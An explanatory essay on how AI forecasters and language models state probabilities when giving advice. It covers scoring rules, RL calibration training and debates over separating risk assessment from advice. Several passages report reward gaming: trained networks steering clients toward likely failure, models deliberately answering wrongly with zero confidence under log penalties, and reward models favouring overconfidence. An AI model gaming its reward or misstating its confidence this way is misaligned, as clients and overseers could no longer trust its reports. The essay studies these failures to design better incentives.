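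### What separate conversations can't reveal

A mismatch between two conversations doesn't show that advising distorts a probability. The model may honestly state a risk of 0.3 for the patient and then fail to apply the threshold of 0.2, as many models failed to apply the penalties. It may also reason differently each time. When Smolin and Wilder sampled separate lines of reasoning about a case, a model's probability reports generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same line. Some disagreement is therefore expected when a model reasons afresh in each conversation.

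Perfect consistency between the separate answers wouldn't rule out distortion either. A model might give a 0.3 chance of illness in one conversation and recommend treatment in another, which is consistent, but when asked for both at once, it might recommend treatment and cite a 0.5 chance of illness as the reason. Separate conversations remove the recommendation's influence on the stated probability, the effect an experiment on distortion needs to measure.

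None of these studies made a randomised comparison between a probability given alone and one given in the same reply as a recommendation. Smolin and Wilder already have most of what this experiment needs, including patients whose kidney disease status is known, a request for a probability and a request for a screening recommendation. They would only need to add a request for both in one reply. If individual reported probabilities vary by about 0.1, as they did in the diagnosis experiments, 500 patients would easily be enough to detect an average shift of 0.05, but probably not the small accompanying loss of accuracy.

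## Scoring a forecaster whose forecast decides the action

A forecaster can still have a reason to misstate a probability when asked for it in its own conversation. If a client acts on the number, the forecaster can use it to choose the client's action without recommending anything. A proper scoring rule should give an honest forecast the best expected score, but it can fail to do so once the forecast influences what the client does.

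### Steering a client towards failure

Suppose a client can take action A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. A forecaster knows both probabilities and states a probability of success for each action. The client takes the action with the higher forecast, sees whether it succeeds, and gives the forecaster a score of 1 minus the squared error of the forecast for that action. Nobody learns whether the other action would have succeeded.

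| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Forecaster's expected score | Client's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.91 | 0.1 |

The forecaster gains 0.15 by steering the client towards an action that will probably fail. An honest forecast of p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p approaches 0 or 1. Certain failure therefore scores as well as certain success, so the forecaster does best when the client takes the more predictable action.

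Checking the forecaster's record would not reveal the lie, because the false forecast is for A, which the client never tries. Over many such cases, B would succeed 10% of the time, as forecast, so the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated.

The client could ask for a single probability of success instead of one for each action, but that question may have no right answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. If distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain, every forecast is wrong. Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may not score best. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and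 colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast influences the event, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Asking for a forecast under each action avoids this problem, but it gives the forecaster an opportunity to steer the client's choice.

### When ordinary scoring still works

The problem disappears if the forecaster has no stake in the action, the action doesn't affect the event's probability, and the client observes the event whichever action they take. The forecast can then change the action, but not the event or whether anyone scores the forecast.

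Treatment can't change whether a patient is already ill, so that outcome meets the second condition. If every patient later has a definitive test, a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster with no stake in the treatment good reason to report its actual estimate of 0.3.

If only treated patients are tested, the forecaster can again gain by misreporting. Suppose it loses the squared error for each tested patient and nothing for the others, and it believes the probability for a patient is 0.3. Reporting 0.3 leads to treatment, a test and an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.19, just below the treatment threshold of 0.2, avoids the test and the loss. If the forecast is instead about whether the patient will recover, the forecaster can steer the treatment decision to improve its score even when the client always sees the outcome, because treatment affects recovery.

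### Tying the score to success

Othman and Sandholm analysed the steering problem in 2010. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they proved that if the client always takes the action that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast for that action. The score in the example treats success and failure alike, which is why B can beat A.

The solution in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) is to score success and failure differently. The rule amounts to 1 point for success and 0 for failure, minus the squared error in either case. An honest forecast of p now has an expected score of p − p(1 − p), or p². That is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so the forecaster wants the client to take A and gains nothing by misstating A's chances.

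The forecaster can still misstate B's chances freely, as long as the figure stays below 0.6. Othman and Sandholm showed that no score can strictly reward honesty about every action if the client chooses without randomness, because nobody tests the forecasts for actions not taken.

The relative weights of success and accuracy also matter. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a "suitably scaled" proper score to a reward based on the client's outcome can make the combined reward strictly favor accuracy. If the squared error counted five times as much in the example, A would be worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and B 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, so the forecaster would steer the client to B again.

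The limit on what a client can learn is stricter when there are more than two possible outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and a client who always follows the recommendation. They prove that if a payment never rewards a bad recommendation, it can strictly reward the expert for honestly forecasting the outcome's expected value to the client, but nothing else about the outcome. For example, it can't strictly reward an honest forecast of the probability of a particular side effect, because a bonus for getting such details right would favour actions whose details are easy to predict.

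In their example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, an honest expert scores 0.1 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad action, under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better.

Chen and Kash's score for clients with several outcomes depends only on the expected value that the forecast implies, so it can't reward honesty about the whole forecast for the chosen action, although they say it does. If the outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, a forecast that 0.5 is certain gets the same score as a forecast of an even chance of 0 or 1.

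Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment that works is equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's result. Suppose a client offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended action succeeds, at prices that rise steadily from zero to $1. An expert who gives A a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance would buy about 60 shares after recommending A, stopping when the price reaches 60 cents, and expect a profit of about $18. After recommending B, the same expert would buy about 10 shares and expect a profit of about 50 cents. The expert therefore does best by honestly recommending A, and the number of shares bought reveals the probability the expert assigns to its success.

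When a client consults several experts, in general none of them can be allowed to profit if the project fails. The client therefore can't reward sceptics by letting them bet against the project.

The client must also be able to say what each outcome is worth. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that an outcome might change what the client values or whether the client can report those values honestly. In the medical example, patients who disagree about how bad a missed illness is compared with a needless treatment would need different payments.

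### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash prove that a score can strictly reward honesty about every action if each action always has some chance of being taken. They assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) construct such a score simply by dividing an ordinary proper score by the probability with which the client took the action.

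Suppose the client takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.9 × (0.76/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91/0.1) = 1.67. Reporting 0.05 for A reduces this to about 1.37. Dividing each score by the probability of the action taken cancels that probability out of the expected total, so each forecast counts in full and the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action is more likely.

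Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions less likely to be marked unless those questions carry proportionally more weight. Randomising without this weighting would not be enough. In the example, the forecaster would score 0.775 on average by being honest and 0.865 by telling the lie about A.

Keeping the forecaster honest this way means the client sometimes takes the worse action. With a 10% chance of B, the client's overall chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.55. A 1% chance would reduce it only to 0.595, but the forecaster's score would be multiplied by 100 whenever the client took B. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. Few doctors, for example, would withhold treatment at random to keep a forecaster honest. Hudson also notes that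 very small probabilities require very large amounts of data when training an AI system.

### Competing forecasters

Competition can make steering worse if clients pay forecasters for improving on each other. Chen and colleagues describe a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

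If this forecaster is honest, the company invests in wind and pays the forecaster nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the forecaster corrects the solar figure but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which is the worse option, and the forecaster earns an expected 2/9 for the correction.

Hudson proposes a form of competition that removes this incentive. Two forecasters each receive their own accuracy score minus the other's, and the client believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B in the original example. The client takes B and both score zero. If one forecaster instead reported 0.6 for A, the client would take A, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.55², or about 0.30, on average. Making the outcome more predictable doesn't help either forecaster, because it raises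 both accuracy scores equally.

This method doesn't require the client to put a value on each outcome, as outcome-based pay does, or to take bad actions, as randomising does. But Hudson's proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, so its result might not hold if they have different information.

### A forecaster who cares about the action

In all these cases, the forecaster cares about the action only because it affects the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies a forecaster who benefits from the action itself, like the human advisers who received a commission. In his example, a mayor asks a forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor's choice doesn't affect the rain, and everyone sees whether it rains,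 so an ordinary proper score would work if the forecaster had no stake in the choice.

Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is above 0.5. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4 and values the booking at 0.1. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, reporting 0.4 honestly gives an expected score of 0.76. Reporting 0.51 lowers the expected score by 0.11², or about 0.01, but gains the booking, for a total of about 0.85.

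Boutilier proposes subtracting the forecaster's benefit from the payment. If the mayor deducts 0.1 whenever the ceremony is in the hall, the false report earns about 0.75 in total, and honest reporting again earns the most. He proves that every payment that restores honesty must be a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the action taken. The forecaster only has to be able to check the mayor's decision afterwards, not know in advance how the mayor will decide.

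The mayor, however, has to know what each action is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows each of these values to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. Suppose the mayor deducts 0.09 instead of 0.1. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 will now be honest, but one who believes it is 0.45 will still report 0.51, because the lie lowers its expected score by 0.0036 and gains it 0.01. This does limited harm, since the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall when the chance of rain is close to 0.5.

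A mayor who didn't know the benefit could instead multiply the score by ten. Reporting 0.51 instead of 0.4 would then lower the forecaster's expected score by 0.12, which is more than the booking is worth. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on paid advice that passes through language models, shows that this works against a stake in the decision but not against influence over the scoring. If a model reads an adviser's report and then judges whether the advice was good, a persuasive report can raise its own score, and multiplying the payment also multiplies the gain from such persuasion. The report should therefore be able to influence the client's decision but not the judgement that determines the adviser's pay.

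### From incentives to trained models

These theorems identify which reports score highest. They don't show that any trained language model steers its clients, because a model might never have been rewarded for forecasts that changed someone's action, or might not have learned to exploit such a reward.

Hudson's experiment shows that a trained system can learn to steer, though the conditions strongly favoured steering. Small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated client. Hudson trained them for accuracy and deliberately let the training signal pass through the client's choice, so training directly adjusted each network to influence that choice. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. Networks trained to compete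 under Hudson's scoring rule did not learn to steer.

Steering also differs from distortion because the forecaster picks the number to bring about an action, not to fit advice already given. Comparing probabilities stated with and without a recommendation could miss steering, because a forecaster who expects the client to act on the number has the same reason to misstate it in both cases. A better test would tell the model, in a random half of cases, that the client has already decided what to do. An honest forecaster would give the same probabilities for each action whether or not it was told this.

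## Training a model to answer and to state its confidence

Developers use *reinforcement learning* to train language models. A model writes many replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The choice of scoring rule can therefore affect whether the model learns to state its confidence accurately or to overstate it.

### How training inflates confidence

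Developers often base the score on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these reward models give higher scores to confident replies. They added a random confidence rating, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to replies that people had preferred or rejected. The reward models consistently scored a reply higher with a high rating than with a low one, even if people had rejected it. People sometimes reject replies that aren't wrong, so a high rating is justified for some rejected replies, but not for all of them.

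It is less clear how much this bias inflates confidence in practice. After Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model, its calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because its accuracy rose. But the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model had no ratings to score. When the researchers added that request to some of the prompts, calibration error was higher in 9 of the 12 comparisons than it was after ordinary training. That is better evidence that the bias worsens calibration, although the results for a second model, Mistral 7B, were more mixed.

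One of their remedies removes the confidence rating before the reward model scores the reply, then adds a bonus for high confidence if the reply scored above the recent average and a penalty if it scored below. This reduced Llama's calibration error in all 12 comparisons. In theory, though, it has the same flaw as the bets in Prasad's debates. The bonus grows linearly with confidence, so if a reply's expected score is even slightly above average, the model gains most by stating complete confidence.

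Another problem is that many tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing in this way, and they compare the models to students facing hard exam questions.

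This explains why a model guesses, but not why it states high confidence in the guess, since a score for correctness alone doesn't depend on the stated number. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The score is highest when a model puts all its probability on a single correct response, so training pushes its token probabilities towards 1. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its verbal confidence also became less informative, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

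### One reward for the answer and the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model both to give good answers and to state its confidence accurately. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. This is the rule that Chen and Kash devised for forecasters, applied to whether an answer is correct instead of whether an action succeeds.

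Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so:

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

Stating a confidence of q when the chance of being right is p lowers the model's expected score by (q − p)², so the model does best to state p. Its expected score is then p², so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. If the model states its confidence accurately, its expected score is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80% chance. Claiming 90% confidence in the first answer would lower its expected score to 0.09.

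This reward also suits people with different decision thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a quiz proposed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). A right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points.

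Suppose a model takes this quiz at every threshold between 0 and 1, and answers whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that with any weighted average of the results as its reward, the model can't gain by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains the model to state a confidence that people with many different thresholds could use, though it gives less weight to those who need near certainty.

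Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. This table shows the results on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other sets of questions that the model was not trained on.

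| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of its HotpotQA answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Its calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, so we can't assume the improvement would carry over to medical advice.

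The separate confidence model did nearly as well on HotpotQA. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the separate model had the same calibration error as RLCR (0.10) and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Its main drawback is that it requires training and running a second large model.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. The analysis helped, but the reward mattered much more. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.09 without the analysis, while the model trained only for correctness had an error of 0.34 even with it.

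### Penalties that reward wrong answers

The reward must include the point for correctness, because with the squared-error penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This is the same trick as steering a client towards an action that will predictably fail. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the squared-error penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

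Even with the point for correctness, some proper scoring rules don't work. A *logarithmic* penalty charges −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model then expects:

expected reward = p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong has an expected reward of 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, so the model scores better by deliberately giving the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues calculate that this is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh the penalty on a right answer, because that penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

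They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. After training with the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. With the squared-error penalty, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of only 0.02.

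The squared-error penalty can also fail if it is too large. Doubling it makes an honest model's expected reward 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B, using HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
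| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, where the theory predicts that wrong answers earn the most reward. Sometimes the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Admitting ignorance can be useful, but these replies replaced answers that had some chance of being right, which someone with a low decision threshold might have wanted.

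The logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy by at most 6 points on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to zero on another. Cutting the penalty to about a fifth of its size kept accuracy close to that of training that rewarded only correctness.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally but still give the highest expected reward for stating the true probability. Models trained with a lighter penalty for overconfidence tended to be more overconfident. In theory, all the models should have learned to state the true probability, so training evidently doesn't reach the theoretical optimum in practice.

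### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives a single reward for the whole reply. If a model solves a problem correctly but states 10% confidence, the reply receives 0.19, whereas the same answer stated with high confidence would receive nearly 1. Training therefore reinforces the good reasoning less, along with the inaccurate confidence.

Ma and colleagues avoid this with *Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization* (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training applies the score for correctness only to the tokens before the marker, and the score for calibration only to those after it.

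The calibration score also uses the model's success rate across eight attempts at each problem. The target for its confidence in an attempt combines that rate with whether the attempt was right. If six attempts succeed and the two parts count equally, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one.

Ma and colleagues say that separation is necessary because accuracy and calibration conflict. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more common raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it.

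This argument treats accuracy as fixed, but raising accuracy can also improve calibration. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right, and states 95% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 89%, which is 29 points too high. If training raises its accuracy to 70% and it still states those confidences, its average confidence rises to 90.5%, which is only 20.5 points too high. Damani and colleagues also prove that the most accurate and honest model gets the highest RLCR reward, so any conflict must come from how training reaches that point.

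Separating the signals may still help in practice. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method. This table shows the average results over five sets of mathematics problems and three of programming problems.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error | Programming accuracy | Programming calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 51.4% | 0.287 |
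| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |

DCPO was more accurate than RLCR, but only slightly better calibrated. It also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on at least three of the mathematics sets. On a 2024 competition, for example, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for RLCR.

The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is weaker than Ma and colleagues suggest. When both models had to state their confidence, RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training on three of the five mathematics sets, and it fell behind only on two competitions with 30 questions each. In programming, RLCR was more consistently behind. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy with RLCR was at most about 2 points lower than with correctness-only training.

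When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258. They attribute this to the conflict between the two goals. But RLCR doesn't separate the signals either, and its error was 0.139, so the choice of reward probably matters too.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, so a model scores best by stating the median of the possible targets rather than their mean. In the example with six successes out of eight, a model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would score best by stating 87.5%, although its chance of being right was 75%. This matters less for a model that can tell them apart, which may be why DCPO still did well.

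Other methods also separate the signals. *UCPO* processes rewards for definite and uncertain replies separately so that neither skews the training of the other. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORCE (2026) as training answers and confidence separately and aligning their ordering. That presumably means giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Correct ordering alone would not prevent a model from overstating its confidence.

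Newer models may need less of this training, at least on easy questions. Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5, with no special training, for an answer and its confidence on 99 trivia questions. Its calibration error was 0.05 and its AUROC was 0.94, but it got only eight questions wrong, so these figures are imprecise.

### Training against contradictory probabilities

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. Someone who used these probabilities as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a bet on rain and 50 cents for a bet on no rain, where the winning bet pays $1. They would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1, whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

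In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained models by penalising probabilities that would allow such bets. They found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration did not fix these contradictions. Their method made probabilities more coherent than training on the Brier score did, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

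RLCR reduces some contradictions among a model's stated confidences without targeting them. When Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, the model's confidence in them added up to about 100%, as it should if only one can be right. On other question sets, the total exceeded 100%, but by less than after training for correctness alone.

Coherence doesn't make probabilities accurate. A model that always gave the patient a 0.9 chance of illness and a 0.1 chance of health would be coherent, even if the true chance of illness was 0.3. But this kind of training could help prevent distortion. If a model gives a 0.3 chance of illness when asked alone and 0.5 after recommending treatment, someone could sell it a $1 bet on illness for 50 cents and buy it back for 30. A penalty for that guaranteed loss would discourage the model from changing its probability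 to fit its advice, even if nobody learned whether the patient was ill.

### From correct answers to good advice

DCPO trains the answer and the confidence with separate signals, but the model still produces both in the same context. The confidence tokens come after the reasoning and the answer, so what the model has just written can influence the confidence it states. Both signals also change the same network, so training the confidence could indirectly affect the answers.

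Calibration training could still reduce the effect of committing to an answer. If having its own answer in context makes a model overconfident, a proper scoring rule penalises the overconfidence, and the model may learn to state lower probabilities. This correction would be reliable only on questions similar to those in training.

As an alternative, Kale trains a small predictor whose only input is the model's internal activity before it answers. The predictor is trained to match the estimate that a probe makes from the model's activity after the answer. It recovered much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer. A similar predictor could estimate the chance of illness before the model writes a recommendation, though the model's activity might already reflect the recommendation it is likely to make.

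These methods mostly train models to state their confidence in answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Meyer and colleagues exclude subjective advice from their analysis. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* is more relevant because it aims to help people judge when to override a model's decision. But confidence that a decision is correct is different from the probability of the event the decision depends on.

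Seo and colleagues trained models to make their confidence depend more on the answer they had given, which could be counterproductive when a model gives advice. The training is sensible for trivia, because a wrong answer deserves less confidence than a right one. But the chance that a patient is ill should be the same whether the model has just written "treat" or "don't treat". A model that had learned to adjust its confidence to its answer might also adjust the chance of illness to fit its advice.

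Advice would also need a different reward, because recommending treatment can be right even if the patient turns out to be healthy. One option is to train the model to minimise the harm from its recommendation plus the squared error of its stated chance of illness. For the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness, recommending treatment and stating 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91. Stating 0.6 raises this to 1.00, so training would discourage overstating the chance. The model also couldn't reduce its forecast error by giving bad advice, because its recommendation can't change whether the patient is already ill.

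Small distortions would be much harder to train away because they add so little to the expected loss that ordinary variation in outcomes could easily hide them.

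## Proposals to keep the forecast apart from the advice

Any proposal to separate a model's forecasts from its advice assumes that an expert can say how probable something is without judging what people should do about it. Philosophers of science argued over that assumption in the 1950s.

### Can an expert only report probabilities?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad different mistakes would be. His argument has four premises:

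1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that its probability is high enough.
3. How high is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

It follows that scientists, as scientists, make value judgements. In Rudner's example, a tester should be very sure that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting that claim. The tester can accept a batch of belt buckles at a lower probability, because a faulty buckle does little harm. This is the same decision threshold, applied to accepting a claim instead of choosing a treatment.

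The obvious objection to the first premise is that a scientist could state the probability of a hypothesis and let other people decide whether it is high enough to accept the hypothesis. Rudner replied that settling on a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Reporting a probability therefore also requires a value judgement, if accepting any hypothesis does.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, turned the objection into an argument of its own:

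1. The same hypothesis bears on many different actions, and a mistake about it costs more in some than in others.
2. Each action therefore has its own threshold.
3. Anyone who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all applies a single threshold, which will be wrong for some of the actions.

Scientists who want to do the most good should give everyone the probability that a hypothesis is true, rather than accept or reject it, and let each person weigh the consequences for themselves.

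Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child, and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough. The two readers in the treatment example, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, have the same problem, since neither "ill" nor "healthy" suits both.

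Jeffrey also quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that "accepting" a hypothesis means choosing the action one would take if it were true. The action is different from the hypothesis, even if the two are closely connected. A model confuses them when it treats "you should have the treatment" as though it meant "you are ill".

Jeffrey's case against accepting hypotheses is convincing, but his answer to Rudner's point about probabilities is much weaker. He says only that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. He counts Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and concedes that these difficulties might be fatal. Another is that science doesn't look the way he describes, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

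Proper scoring rules offer a better answer. If Rudner is right that choosing a number is a decision, then that decision needs some penalty for getting the number wrong, but the penalty doesn't have to depend on how much the error would harm the patient. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 does best to report 0.3, however the patient weighs needless treatment against a missed illness.

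This works only if the forecaster has a definite belief. Someone who has only skimmed the records might put the risk anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and whether they should keep reading depends on the stakes. Values can therefore properly affect how much work goes into a probability, but it doesn't follow that they should push the number up or down.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion, partly because of the form in which advisers have to report their results. For example, if a form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, an adviser who believes the probability is 0.3 may have to consider which misunderstanding would be worse. A language model can usually write "30%", so it has less need to rely on value judgments when reporting a probability.

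As an alternative to reporting probabilities, Jeffrey mentioned that the scientist could make a separate decision for each use of the hypothesis. Few scientists could do this for everyone who relies on their work, but a language model can, because it answers people one at a time and they can tell it how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Jeffrey's argument is therefore an objection to giving a verdict without a probability when it may reach readers for whom the mistakes would be more or less serious, not to AI systems giving advice.

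### Regulators who tried to separate the two

In the 1970s, US agencies fought bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. An agency could easily adjust its estimate of a risk to suit the rule it wanted, and Congress asked whether somebody else should make the estimates. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report distinguished *risk assessment*, estimating the harm a substance does, from *risk management*, deciding what to do by weighing that estimate alongside costs and politics. It recommended that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between them.

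However, the committee advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. It thought the basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganising would not fix. It also thought that separation would make assessors slower to respond to regulators' needs, and that the two groups ought to talk to each other. The agencies' past experience showed no clear advantage for any one structure.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, planned to have one office assess cancer risks and another draft the standards. It had so few staff that the same people ended up doing both, according to the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*. This obstacle hardly applies to a language model, since starting a second conversation is easy.

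European food law separates the two roles. The European Food Safety Authority says this separation has transformed the safety of Europe's food, in a passage in barfblog's *EU vs North America uses of risk analysis* (2014). But the Authority is part of the arrangement it praises, and it admits that people can still be unsure who is responsible for what.

Separating the tasks also leaves some judgements inside the assessment, as the National Research Council recognised. Suppose 10% of rats develop cancer at a dose of 100 units, and people typically receive 1 unit. If people respond as rats do and the risk is proportional to the dose, 0.1% of them will develop cancer. If doses below 5 units are harmless, none will. The data may not show which assumption is right, and an assessor who favours a ban can choose the one that gives the higher risk.

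The proposed solution was to write guidelines that settle such choices in advance, with exceptions where the science justifies them. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) says the purpose is to keep these choices from depending on the discretion of individual assessors or the influence of managers who already want a particular result. Guidelines make it harder to tailor an estimate to a case, but someone still has to choose them. The workplace agency's 1980 cancer guidelines reflected the policy views of the officials then in charge, and their successors planned changes that reflected their own views.

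Developers could do something similar with a language model by fixing how it should estimate a risk, such as which records to use and which population to compare the patient with, before it starts generating a recommendation.

### What went wrong

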